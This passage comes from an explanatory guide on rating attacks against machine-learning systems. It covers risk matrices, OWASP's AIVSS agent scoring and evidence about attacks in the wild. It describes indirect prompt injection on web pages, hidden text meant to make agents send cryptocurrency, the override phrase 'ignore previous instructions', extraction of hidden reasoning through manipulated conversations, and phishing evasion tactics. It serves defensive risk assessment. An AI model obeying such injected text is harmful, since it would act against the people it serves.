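The lower limit is 0 if the sum is negative. For B, both limits are 0.1, so the chance is 0.1 whether or not the requirements are independent. For A, the limits are 0 and 0.6. The chance is near 0.6 if the same skilled people meet all three requirements, and near 0 if people who meet one seldom meet the others. A therefore ranks above B unless its requirements are rarely met together.

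Taking the minimum is reasonable for rough ratings, or for requirements that usually go together. But it ignores the number of requirements, so an attack with ten requirements, each rated 0.6, scores the same as an attack with one requirement rated 0.6.

Sometimes one requirement can substitute for another. Suppose an attack needs either the real parameters (0.1) or a good surrogate (0.6). If everyone who can get the parameters could also train a surrogate, the chance of having at least one is 0.6, the larger score. If the two are independent, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. The assessor then multiplies the result by the scores for whatever else the attack needs.

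For separate routes to the same harm, the assessor works out the likelihood of each complete route and then combines them, as in Bitton and colleagues' attack graph:

Chance that at least one route works = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × …

This assumes independence, and also that someone tries every route. If a failed attempt gets the attacker caught, the likelihood of the route they would choose is a better estimate.

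| Case | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| The attacker needs every item | Multiply, with each score conditional on the earlier ones |
| One item can replace another | Take the larger score, or slightly more if different people have each item |
| Several complete routes lead to the same harm | Combine the routes with the formula above |
| The items are costs in the same unit, such as dollars | Add |

An average suits none of these cases. It is useful for combining several people's estimates of the same thing, such as three experts' estimates of how hard the parameters are to get.

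### Reversed rankings in risk matrices

An assessor must still combine likelihood with impact, and many organisations do this with a risk matrix like NIST's. Cox (2008) analysed such matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.

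Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example of such a reversal from Cox's work. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks arguably get the highest frequency rating. The one-ounce leak counts as negligible in severity, so its overall rating is Medium, while the ten-pound leak is rated High. But the one-ounce leaks total 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other machine loses.

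Cox also warns that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. A small invented matrix shows how. It splits likelihood and impact at 0.5 and rates a risk Low if both are below that, High if both are above, and Medium otherwise. Suppose that for every attack, likelihood and impact add up to 0.75:

| Likelihood | Impact | Likelihood × impact | Rating |
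|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

On this line, every attack rated Medium is a smaller risk than every attack rated Low, so the matrix puts every such pair in the wrong order and ranking them at random would be more accurate. Attacks on machine learning may well follow a similar pattern, because owners usually guard their most valuable systems most closely.

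### Arithmetic on ranks

Some methods replace the words for each level with numbers and multiply them. Krisper objects that adding or multiplying these numbers is invalid because the levels form an ordinal scale. Like places in a race, they show the order but not the size of the gaps.

The result can depend entirely on how somebody numbered the levels. Krisper lists several numberings, including 1 to 5 and a doubling scale of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Both preserve the order of the levels, but they rank these two invented attacks differently:

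| Attack | Likelihood | Impact | Product on the 1–5 scale | Product on the doubling scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a water plant | Very low | Very high | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 16 = 16 |
| Theft of old chat logs | Low | Medium | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

If each step in harm means ten times as much damage, even the doubling scale understates the sabotage.

Krisper recommends replacing matrices with estimated ranges, a simulation and a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. Krisper's group was developing a tool for this kind of assessment, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but readers can check the arithmetic independently.

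Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends matrices as a way to get people talking, keep a workshop on track and direct attention to the highest-priority risks. A good discussion is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the resulting ranking is right. Talbot also replies that critics often judge a poorly defined matrix without the inputs people would use in practice. According to a review in JPT, an oil-industry magazine, some of the flaws can be corrected and others are more problematic. For instance, clearer definitions would help with vague levels, but any matrix with a few broad levels will still give some unequal risks the same rating. Cox's conclusion is milder than Krisper's: he recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them.

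Even a perfect ranking can lead to poor spending. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that working down a priority list does not reliably reduce risk the most when the benefits of different measures are correlated. Suppose two fixes for the same attack would save $100,000 and $90,000 a year separately but only $110,000 together, and a fix for another attack would save $50,000. A company that can afford two fixes would choose the first two from a ranked list and save $110,000, when the first and third would save $150,000.

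### AIVSS, a score for AI agents

OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, combines several ordinal ratings in one formula. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

The calculation starts with a flaw's CVSS base score, which ranges from 0 to 10. This score combines how easy an attack is with the damage it does to the vulnerable system and to other systems. The vehicle standard borrows only the part that measures ease of attack. According to *CRESS* (2026), a paper on scoring hardware attacks, CVSS long calculated its score from separate exploitability and impact scores, but version 4.0 uses a lookup table. Experts scored groups of similar flaws, and the calculator subtracts points if a flaw is less severe than the worst in its group. AIVSS requires version 4.0.

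The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The last column below is a judgement about what each factor mainly affects and isn't part of AIVSS:

| Factor | Scores 1 if | Mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts in production or critical systems without human approval | Both |
| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools | Both |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions | Likelihood |
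| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | Likelihood |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies widely and safeguards are weak | Likelihood |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | Impact |
| Persistence | It keeps long-term memory across sessions | Both |
| Identity | It can switch roles or cross between customers' accounts | Impact |
| Multi-agent | It works in complex arrangements with other agents | Impact |
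| Self-modification | It can alter its tools or control flow, or generate and run code | Impact |

Two formulas give the final score:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones. A score of at least 4.0 is Medium, at least 7.0 is High, and at least 9.0 is Critical.

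In one of OWASP's worked examples, malware on a technician's laptop feeds false readings to an agent that runs a city's water treatment. The agent shuts off the water and starts an unnecessary decontamination. The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.9, which is Medium. The agent gets 1 for autonomy, tools, context, opacity, multi-agent and self-modification, 0.5 for language, non-determinism and persistence, and 0 for identity. The sum is 7.5. With a working demonstration and no effective defences:

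Uplift = (10 − 6.9) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 2.26

AIVSS = (6.9 + 2.26) × 1.00 = 9.16, reported as 9.2 (Critical)

The CVSS part of this example counts no damage to other systems, although the city loses its water. That conflicts with OWASP's own advice to count every system the agent can reach through its tools. It also seems inconsistent with the full point for multi-agent, which OWASP justifies by the agent's links to "downstream physical infrastructure systems". The CVSS score of 6.9 may therefore be too low even before the agent factors are applied.

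### Where likelihood enters the score

CVSS includes the ease of an attack, so the base score already contains part of C, the chance that an attacker meets the preconditions, and S, the chance of success. The threat multiplier adds evidence about whether the attack works and whether anyone uses it. But it changes only the uplift, which leaves it little influence on severe flaws. Here are three of OWASP's examples with each multiplier, assuming weak defences:

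| Exploit status | Misuse of an agent's tools (CVSS 9.4) | Water plant (CVSS 6.9) | Gradual change of an agent's goal (CVSS 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using it | 9.9 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| A demonstration exists | 9.9 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| No known exploit | 9.7 | 8.1 | 4.7 |

OWASP sets the first two multipliers close together because prompt injections need no special software and other AI systems can turn a description into a working attack. These are good reasons to expect attackers to copy a demonstration easily, but they give little evidence about A, the chance that somebody will attack a particular organisation. AIVSS also has no entry for motive or for the number of potential attackers.

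The mitigation factor can reflect lower likelihood, lower impact or both. Because it never falls below 0.67, even a defence that always works lowers the score by only a third. OWASP justifies this minimum by saying that agents are unpredictable, but calls the value provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report results.

Autonomy and tool use raise both likelihood and impact. An agent that needs approval for each action gives a person the chance to stop an attack, which lowers S. An agent that acts alone can also do more damage before anyone notices. OWASP mostly describes the agent factors as increasing the damage from a flaw, and accordingly scores read-only tools at 0. But a stranger can still attack an agent that only reads web pages by hiding instructions in one. The doctored CV, for example, only requires the recruiter's tool to read it. An assessor should therefore consider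 what an agent reads separately from what it can change.

Combining everything into one number also hides how much a safeguard helps. If a person had to approve every action of the water-treatment agent, its autonomy score would fall from 1 to 0 and its AIVSS score from 9.2 to 8.9. Yet an alert operator who checked the readings against another source could prevent the shutdown. The assessor could also count the approval step as a strong mitigation, which would lower the AIVSS score to 5.9, but that would count the same safeguard twice.

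### What changed between versions

An earlier version of AIVSS averaged the CVSS score and the sum of the agent factors, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. OWASP gave the example of an attacker who plants malicious code in a software library that agents use, and so takes over the host computer. The flaw had a CVSS score of 9.3, but the agent factors added up to only 1.0, so the final score was 5.0. In version 0.8, the same kind of attack scores 9.7. OWASP had changed both the rule and the factor scores, and recalculating shows how much each change contributed:

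| Sum of agent factors | Old rule (average) | New rule (uplift) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, as in the earlier version | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 6.5, as in version 0.8 | 7.7 | 9.7 |

With the earlier inputs, the new rule alone moves this attack from eighth place among OWASP's ten examples to fourth. With the version 0.8 inputs, the two rules give almost the same order but very different severity ratings. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, still used the averaging rule. It rated a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 (High) at 6.3 (Medium) because the agent had few of the listed capabilities.

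The new rule avoids this problem, since the uplift can't be negative. Taking over a computer is no less serious because the agent on it lacks long-term memory. But the new rule has a weakness of its own. Before mitigation, and with both parts on a scale from 0 to 1, it is equivalent to:

AIVSS = 1 − (1 − CVSS score) × (1 − agent factors × threat multiplier)

This is the formula for separate routes to the same harm, but here the attacker needs both the flaw and the agent. It therefore gives a high score to a trivial flaw in a capable agent. A flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 would score 9.7 in an agent with all ten capabilities. OWASP answers that a large uplift should prompt the owner to restrict the agent instead of just patching the flaw. That is sensible design advice, but it doesn't make the score a good measure of the flaw's risk.

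OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal. It tells assessors not to average them and to treat scores in the same severity band as equal. Seven of its ten examples are Critical, so they tie under that rule. The warning also applies to the formula, which adds ten ordinal ratings and so treats half a point for limited tools as equal to half a point for short-term memory.

When OWASP asked its contributors in December 2025 to rank the ten kinds of risk, they put access-control failures first, closely followed by unsafe control of critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. In the worked examples, these three rank joint third, seventh and last. The comparison is rough, because contributors ranked whole categories, while each example is a single scenario, and the one for goal manipulation has mild consequences. Still, an assessor shouldn't take the order of the examples as the order of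 the risks.

### Severe but improbable attacks

Multiplying likelihood by impact gives the expected loss, a long-run average. For example, a company might face a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that would cost $100 million, as well as about ten small frauds a year that cost $10,000 each. Both have an expected loss of $100,000 a year. If the company has reserves of only $20 million, it can pay for the frauds indefinitely, but the attack would bankrupt it. The expected loss doesn't show this difference, but a loss exceedance curve would.

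Matrices can also hide such attacks. NIST's matrix rates an attack with very high impact and very low likelihood as Low, the same as an attack with low impact that is almost certain to succeed.

Small likelihoods are also the hardest to estimate. If the assessor thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally plausible for the $100 million attack, the average is 0.37% and the expected loss is $370,000, nearly four times the $100,000 given by the middle estimate. The chance of at least one successful attack also grows with the number of systems. If a vendor's agent runs 1,000 water plants, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a successful attack within the year, the chance of at least one is about 63%. If all the plants share a flaw, one attacker might reach many of them at once.

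Impact should override a low likelihood rating when the harm would be irreversible or the organisation could not survive it, particularly if the rating depends on a single secret or on little evidence. A low rating deserves more trust when it depends on several independent obstacles that have each been tested.

The override needs limits, because people can imagine a catastrophe involving almost any system. An organisation could require a review of every attack above a stated level of harm, whatever its likelihood, and then compare the cost of each safeguard with the harm it would prevent. For the water plant, a separate device that keeps chemical doses within safe limits would protect residents from an overdose however an attacker reached the agent. Wolters Kluwer, a business-information company, gives similar advice on industrial accidents. It recommends mapping out the possible accidents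 and checking that the critical controls are reliable, rather than debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4.

A decision tree can apply such a rule routinely. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) describes one used by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Analysts assess separately whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how it would affect essential functions and public well-being. Their answers lead to a recommended action instead of a number. An organisation that designs its own tree can send every attack that threatens lives to a human reviewer, even if nobody has yet exploited the flaw. OWASP is working on a version for AI agents, to be used alongside AIVSS.

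## Checking ratings against attacks that have happened

One input to CISA's decision tree is whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw, which an assessor can't determine from any effort score. Records of past attacks are the best evidence about A, the chance that somebody attempts an attack. An assessor can also use them to check whether the attacks rated most feasible are the ones people use.

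### How many known flaws attackers exploit

Ordinary software provides a base rate, a starting estimate taken from similar cases. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, which would be roughly 1,400 of these. That share has stayed nearly constant, so the number of exploited flaws has presumably doubled too.

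An assessor can start from 1.4% and adjust it for what is known about a particular flaw:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among exploited flaws than among the rest. Suppose a public demonstration is ten times as common among exploited flaws as among the rest (an invented figure). The odds then rise from 1.4:98.6 to 14:98.6, which raises the probability from 1.4% to about 12%.

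This is the chance that someone, somewhere, exploits the flaw. The chance that they use it against a particular company is lower. The base rate also fits some attacks on machine learning poorly. A coding error in a program that hosts models is an ordinary flaw, but prompt injection is a weakness that nearly all language-model applications share and no patch removes. Counting it as one flaw among 100,000 would make it look far too unlikely.

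### A phishing detector's logs from 2022

Before chatbots became common, records of attacks on machine learning were scarce. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched it, "evasion" returned 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6.

They then examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector. It uses image classifiers to check a web page's logo, general appearance and forms, and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. For the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022, it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages until they had found 100 that could be deliberate evasions. This took about 4,600 screenshots, so only about 2% of the pages they reviewed qualified. The rest had been marked uncertain because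 they were unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had changed its logo.

| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Adding duplicate forms or images | 10 |
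| Adding background patterns | 8 |
| Disguising the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some phishers combined tactics. A phisher can use any of these tactics without knowing the model, as long as they realise that detectors read logos and text. Phishers have used several of them for decades to defeat software that reads text in images.

Apruzzese and colleagues can't rule out that some phishers used gradients, because a finished page rarely shows how its author chose the changes. Analysts also saw only pages that left the detector unsure, so they would have missed any evasion that made it confident a page was harmless. So although the logs are good evidence that simple tactics are common, they only weakly support the claim that sophisticated ones are rare.

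### What practitioners reported

A survey from the same year asked people who build machine-learning systems about attacks they had experienced. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, received answers from 139 practitioners, of whom 24 (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. Their descriptions reduce that number considerably:

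| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other attack not aimed at machine learning, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five respondents (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning. In two of the three evasion cases, an autonomous vehicle misread an image, and the respondents doubted that it was deliberate. In the third, job seekers sent spam to improve their chances, as others later did with doctored CVs.

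One of the poisoning cases is more informative. People hired by a partner company to label training data feared that automation would replace them, and they delayed or sabotaged the work. Raff and colleagues later argued that an attacker who wanted to poison signed data might need a job as a labeller. These attackers already had that job, so they met the hardest precondition in most poisoning scenarios without extra effort.

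The survey can't provide an annual attack rate because the question covered any past experience and many respondents' organisations had not yet put a model into use. With five cases among 139 people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. People also forget attacks or don't recognise them. One respondent mentioned only in answer to a later question that users had tested different comments to find out what triggered a spam filter and had shared the results.

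### Prompt injection on the public web

The record is much larger for prompt injection, because attackers often put it on public web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

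Two search engines for internet-connected machines supplied about 3,300 more. The researchers sorted all 15,387 by purpose, and some have more than one:

| Purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, for example by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
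| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The study by Khodayari and colleagues covers only 2,042 sites, so at least 1,617 of them must appear in both of the first two rows. They class disruption as offensive, but much of it probably comes from site owners trying to keep scrapers away. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 81% of the injections, while user contributions such as comments accounted for 1.8%. An assessor who counted all 15,387 injections as attacks would greatly overstate the threat from criminals.

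Like the attack with the doctored CV, 48 injections on 23 sites in these data promoted a job candidate. That count is weak evidence of how often applicants try this, because most CVs go straight to a recruiter and never appear in a web archive.

Researchers at Google also scanned Common Crawl, and the injections they found were mostly pranks, attempts to manipulate search results and messages meant to deter AI agents. A few tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but these were crude. The number classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals for that category, and a rise from 25 pages to 33 would also be 32%, so the figure is better evidence of growing interest than of a large threat.

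Both studies searched for known phrases, so they were certain to find the least inventive attackers. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tell the model to abandon its current task, but many of their search phrases describe that instruction. Both searches would probably have missed an attacker who wrote "suppliers should send invoices to the following new account". Google's scan also missed most social media.

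Criminal use has since become easier to see. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at Forcepoint, another security company, had already noticed the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Neither Forcepoint nor Google had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign at that point.

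### Why prompt injection needs so little knowledge

An attacker usually needs the model's parameters, a surrogate model or many queries to evade an image classifier, but can write a prompt injection as an ordinary sentence. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions in plain language, and the attacker relies on that ability, so a sentence that works on one chatbot has a fair chance of working on another.

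The attacker doesn't need feedback either. They can put the sentence on a page and wait. They only need to know that some AI system will probably read it, and roughly what that system will be doing at the time.

The web data fit this explanation. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, so most injections use standard wording that isn't adapted to a target. About half are in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page and that browsers don't display. Nearly all of these use general labels such as "X-AI" or "X-LLM" rather than labels that name a particular product, such as "X-ChatGPT".

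A prompt injection is easy to attempt because it takes so little knowledge, but it may not succeed. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections, with each page supplied in four formats. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when given plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure, which helps a model tell a comment or a heading from the main text.

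These rates are far below the 40% assumed in the invented recruiting tool example, which gave a likelihood of 29%. With a success rate of 8%, the likelihood would be about 6%. With 1%, it would be 0.7%, which is lower than the 1.9% for the printed glasses. But that calculation assumes only one attempt. If 20 applicants a year try it and each has an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 18%, or about 15% after allowing for the chance that the tool doesn't read hidden text.

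Summarising a web page also differs from scoring a CV, and most of the injections were crude. The firm would learn more by submitting a few dozen doctored CVs to its own tool.

Knowledge helps an attacker who wants a particular result. For example, someone who knows which tools an agent has can name the one that sends payments. Such knowledge is often easy to get, since most of the public applications that Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested revealed their system prompts.

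### Copying commercial models through fake accounts

AI companies have reported large campaigns to copy their models by distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Developers legitimately distill their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

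In a later, larger case, Anthropic told two US senators in June that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to the Taiwanese news site 台灣產經新聞網 (*數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊*, 2026). By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to a summary by ClawBeat (*Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

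The June figures show why limits on individual accounts offer little protection. The campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which is plausible for a busy human user. A limit of 100 exchanges a day per account would not have stopped it if its operators spread the work evenly. A provider has to recognise that thousands of accounts belong to the same campaign. An assessor who scores this attack should therefore treat obtaining accounts as the main obstacle.

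None of these campaigns required access to a model's parameters. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an attempt to obtain its models' protected reasoning, the internal working that users don't see. The operators manipulated their conversations with the models so that the reasoning appeared in the answers, without breaking into a database or defeating any encryption.

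In their grid, Raff and colleagues rated model stealing as infrequent, partly because they doubted that anyone would bother. That doubt is no longer tenable for companies that sell the most capable models, and an assessor there should set A close to 1. The reports are much less relevant to a bank's private credit model, which few outsiders can query and no competitor needs.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they suspect, and outsiders can't inspect the account records. They measured the volume of traffic but inferred who was responsible, so their evidence for the volume is stronger. They can also count only the campaigns they noticed.

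S, the chance of success, can fall even when A is high. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Ten times as much data still gets through at a 90% reduction as at 99%.

### Malicious incidents and research exercises

The MITRE ATLAS catalogue labels each case as an incident (a real crime) or an exercise (a test by researchers). Both kinds show that an attack can work, but only incidents show that somebody with a harmful motive chose it.

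Of the four ATLAS cases described earlier, only the attack on the Chinese tax platform was a crime. Security researchers carried out the attacks on Cylance's antivirus product and Proofpoint's spam filter, and iProov carried out the face-swapping attack on remote identity checks as a test. The criminals needed no knowledge of the model, while the attacks on Cylance and Proofpoint depended on information about how the model scored its inputs. This fits the effort scores, but four cases prove little. Catalogue compilers also choose cases for what readers can learn from them, so the proportions in ATLAS don't measure how common each attack is.

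Research exercises published close together can look like a wave of attacks. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, a browser agent, and another poisoned an agent's memory. These results should raise an assessor's estimate of S for similar agents. They affect A only indirectly, by saving criminals the work of inventing a method.

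### Votes and incidents in the 2026 OWASP list

OWASP publishes a list of the ten most serious security risks in applications built on language models. Unlike OWASP's AIVSS score, which rates a single flaw, the list ranks kinds of risk. OWASP (2026) says the August 2026 edition draws on hundreds of experts and thousands of real incidents. In the September announcement (OWASP, 2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, says the project tested the experts' judgement against those incidents.

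The details of the method come from two security companies that discuss the document. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI. Automated classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them to assign a category. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the weights:

Combined score = 0.75 × practitioners' votes + 0.25 × incident record

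The weights can decide the order. In this invented example, votes and incidents are both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Risk | Votes | Incidents | Score with OWASP's weights | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely feared, seldom recorded | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Moderate on both | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Little feared, often recorded | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The third risk has the worst incident record, but it ranks last under OWASP's weights and first under equal weights. The project's leaders gave incidents the lower weight because they didn't want one year of noisy data to outweigh practitioners' judgment.

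The vote and the incident record differed most on two risks. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, and it kept first place, though on incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. Misinformation, meaning false but convincing output, came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, and it finished seventh. The two rankings were largely similar for the disclosure of sensitive information, which came second, and for excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs), which rose from sixth to third.

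OWASP explains the low count for prompt injection as a result of defence. In a passage that Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes, it argues that teams fight the attack so hard that fewer clean exploits reach public databases. This is plausible, but a low count could have other causes:

- Few attackers may have tried to do serious harm, as the web measurements suggest.
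- Victims may not notice an injection, or may not report it.
- If the classifiers gave each record a single category, a leak that began with a prompt injection could count as disclosure.

Companies could test OWASP's explanation by counting failed injections as well as successful ones. If defences are the reason, company logs should contain many blocked injections, and successful injections should be far more common in poorly defended applications.

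The word "incident" also covers more than attacks. A vulnerability database lists flaws that people have found, whether or not anyone has used them, and attackers use only about 1.4% of such flaws in ordinary software. Misinformation usually involves no attacker, so its high count isn't evidence about A, though it is a good reason to check a model's output. An assessor who uses the list to rate attacks should therefore treat it mainly as a summary of expert opinion, with a modest correction.

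### What a clean record proves

Most organisations have no recorded attacks on their machine-learning systems. How strongly this suggests that attacks are rare depends on how long they have monitored those systems and what share of attacks they would have detected.

Suppose a company has run 100 similar systems for three years, which makes 300 system-years, without seeing an attack. If each system had a chance p of an attack each year, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the annual chance is below 1%. That assumes it would have noticed every attack. A more general version is:

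Upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (system-years × share of attacks noticed)

| Share of attacks noticed | 95% upper bound after 300 system-years |
|---|---|
| All | 1% a year |
| Half | 2% a year |
| One in ten | 10% a year |
| One in a hundred | About one attack per system every year |

In the last row, the clean record proves almost nothing.

The share of attacks that are noticed varies greatly by type. A recruiter who interviews a weak candidate has little reason to suspect hidden text in the CV. Poisoned training data can look like ordinary mistakes. Spam that evades a filter reaches people who may report it, and copying a model through a paid service leaves account records that the provider can search later. An assessor should therefore calculate a separate bound for each type of attack.

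A company can estimate the share by planting harmless test attacks without warning the staff who watch for attacks. If the staff notice 2 out of 20, the best estimate is 10%, but with so few tests the true share could be from about 1% to 32%. The upper bound after 300 system-years would then be between 3% and 80%. More tests would narrow that range much faster than waiting another year.

The calculation also assumes that the systems face independent risks. If 300 companies use the same vendor's chatbot for a year, one new prompt injection could work against all of them in the same week. A year without incidents at any of them is therefore closer to one system-year of evidence than to 300.

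## How attacks become easier and when to rate them again

Once someone finds wording that gets past a particular chatbot, other attackers only have to paste it, so a prompt injection can spread to hundreds of companies within a week. A feasibility rating therefore depends on whether the assessor is considering the attacker who finds the wording or those who copy it, and it can quickly go out of date.

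### Finding an attack and repeating it

Evaluators who certify smart cards, such as bank cards, score two kinds of effort separately. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the European rules. "Identification" is the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works on the product. "Exploitation" is the effort of carrying it out on another copy of the product. Evaluators assume that a different attacker does this, using a step-by-step script from the first.

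Thiebeauld (2015) scores a statistical attack that extracts an encryption key from a secure chip:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month 3 | Under a day 3 |
| Expertise | Expert 5 | Proficient 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical 6 | Public 0 |
| Samples needed | Fewer than ten 0 | Fewer than ten 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised 3 | Specialised 4 |
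| Total | 17 | 9 |

The columns use different scales. Up to a day's work scores 1 point in the first column and 3 in the second, presumably because an attacker has to repeat that work on every card.

The two totals add up to 26. Under the bands that GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, gives for this method, a product whose easiest attack scores 26 resists attackers of "moderate" attack potential. But once somebody publishes the script, only the 9 points in the second column apply. ENISA keeps the columns separate because organisations that rely on the certificates need to know how difficult an attack would be at that stage. It adds that full sharing is the worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep a profitable method to themselves.

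ISO/SAE 21434 has only one column, so the electromagnetic attack on a car's computer could be rated Very Low for the person who worked it out and High for someone repeating it with the same access. Breier and Hou recommend rating for the follower, the person repeating the attack, unless evidence shows that the preparation has to be repeated for every unit. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which leaves plenty of time for others to learn the method.

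The same split can be applied to the printed glasses that fool a face-recognition gate. Suppose somebody publishes a design that works:

| Factor | First attacker | Follower with the published design |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month 4 | Up to a day 0 |
| Expertise | Expert 6 | Layman 0 |
| Knowledge | Strictly confidential 11 | Public 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate 4 | Moderate 4 |
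| Equipment | Standard 0 | Standard 0 |
| Total | 25 (Very low) | 4 (High) |

Someone who copies the published design doesn't need the model's parameters, even if the gate's maker still keeps them secret, so the guard is the only obstacle left. This assumes that one design works for any wearer. If each face needs its own, a published design helps only the person it was made for, but published software that computes new designs could help any attacker if it came with the parameters or a good surrogate model.

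Attacks can also get easier without new research if equipment gets cheaper. ENISA classes tools costing up to €10,000 as standard and those costing up to €200,000 as specialised. If the equipment in Thiebeauld's example fell below €10,000, the total would drop from 26 to 22 and the product would move down one band.

### How little data a poisoner needs

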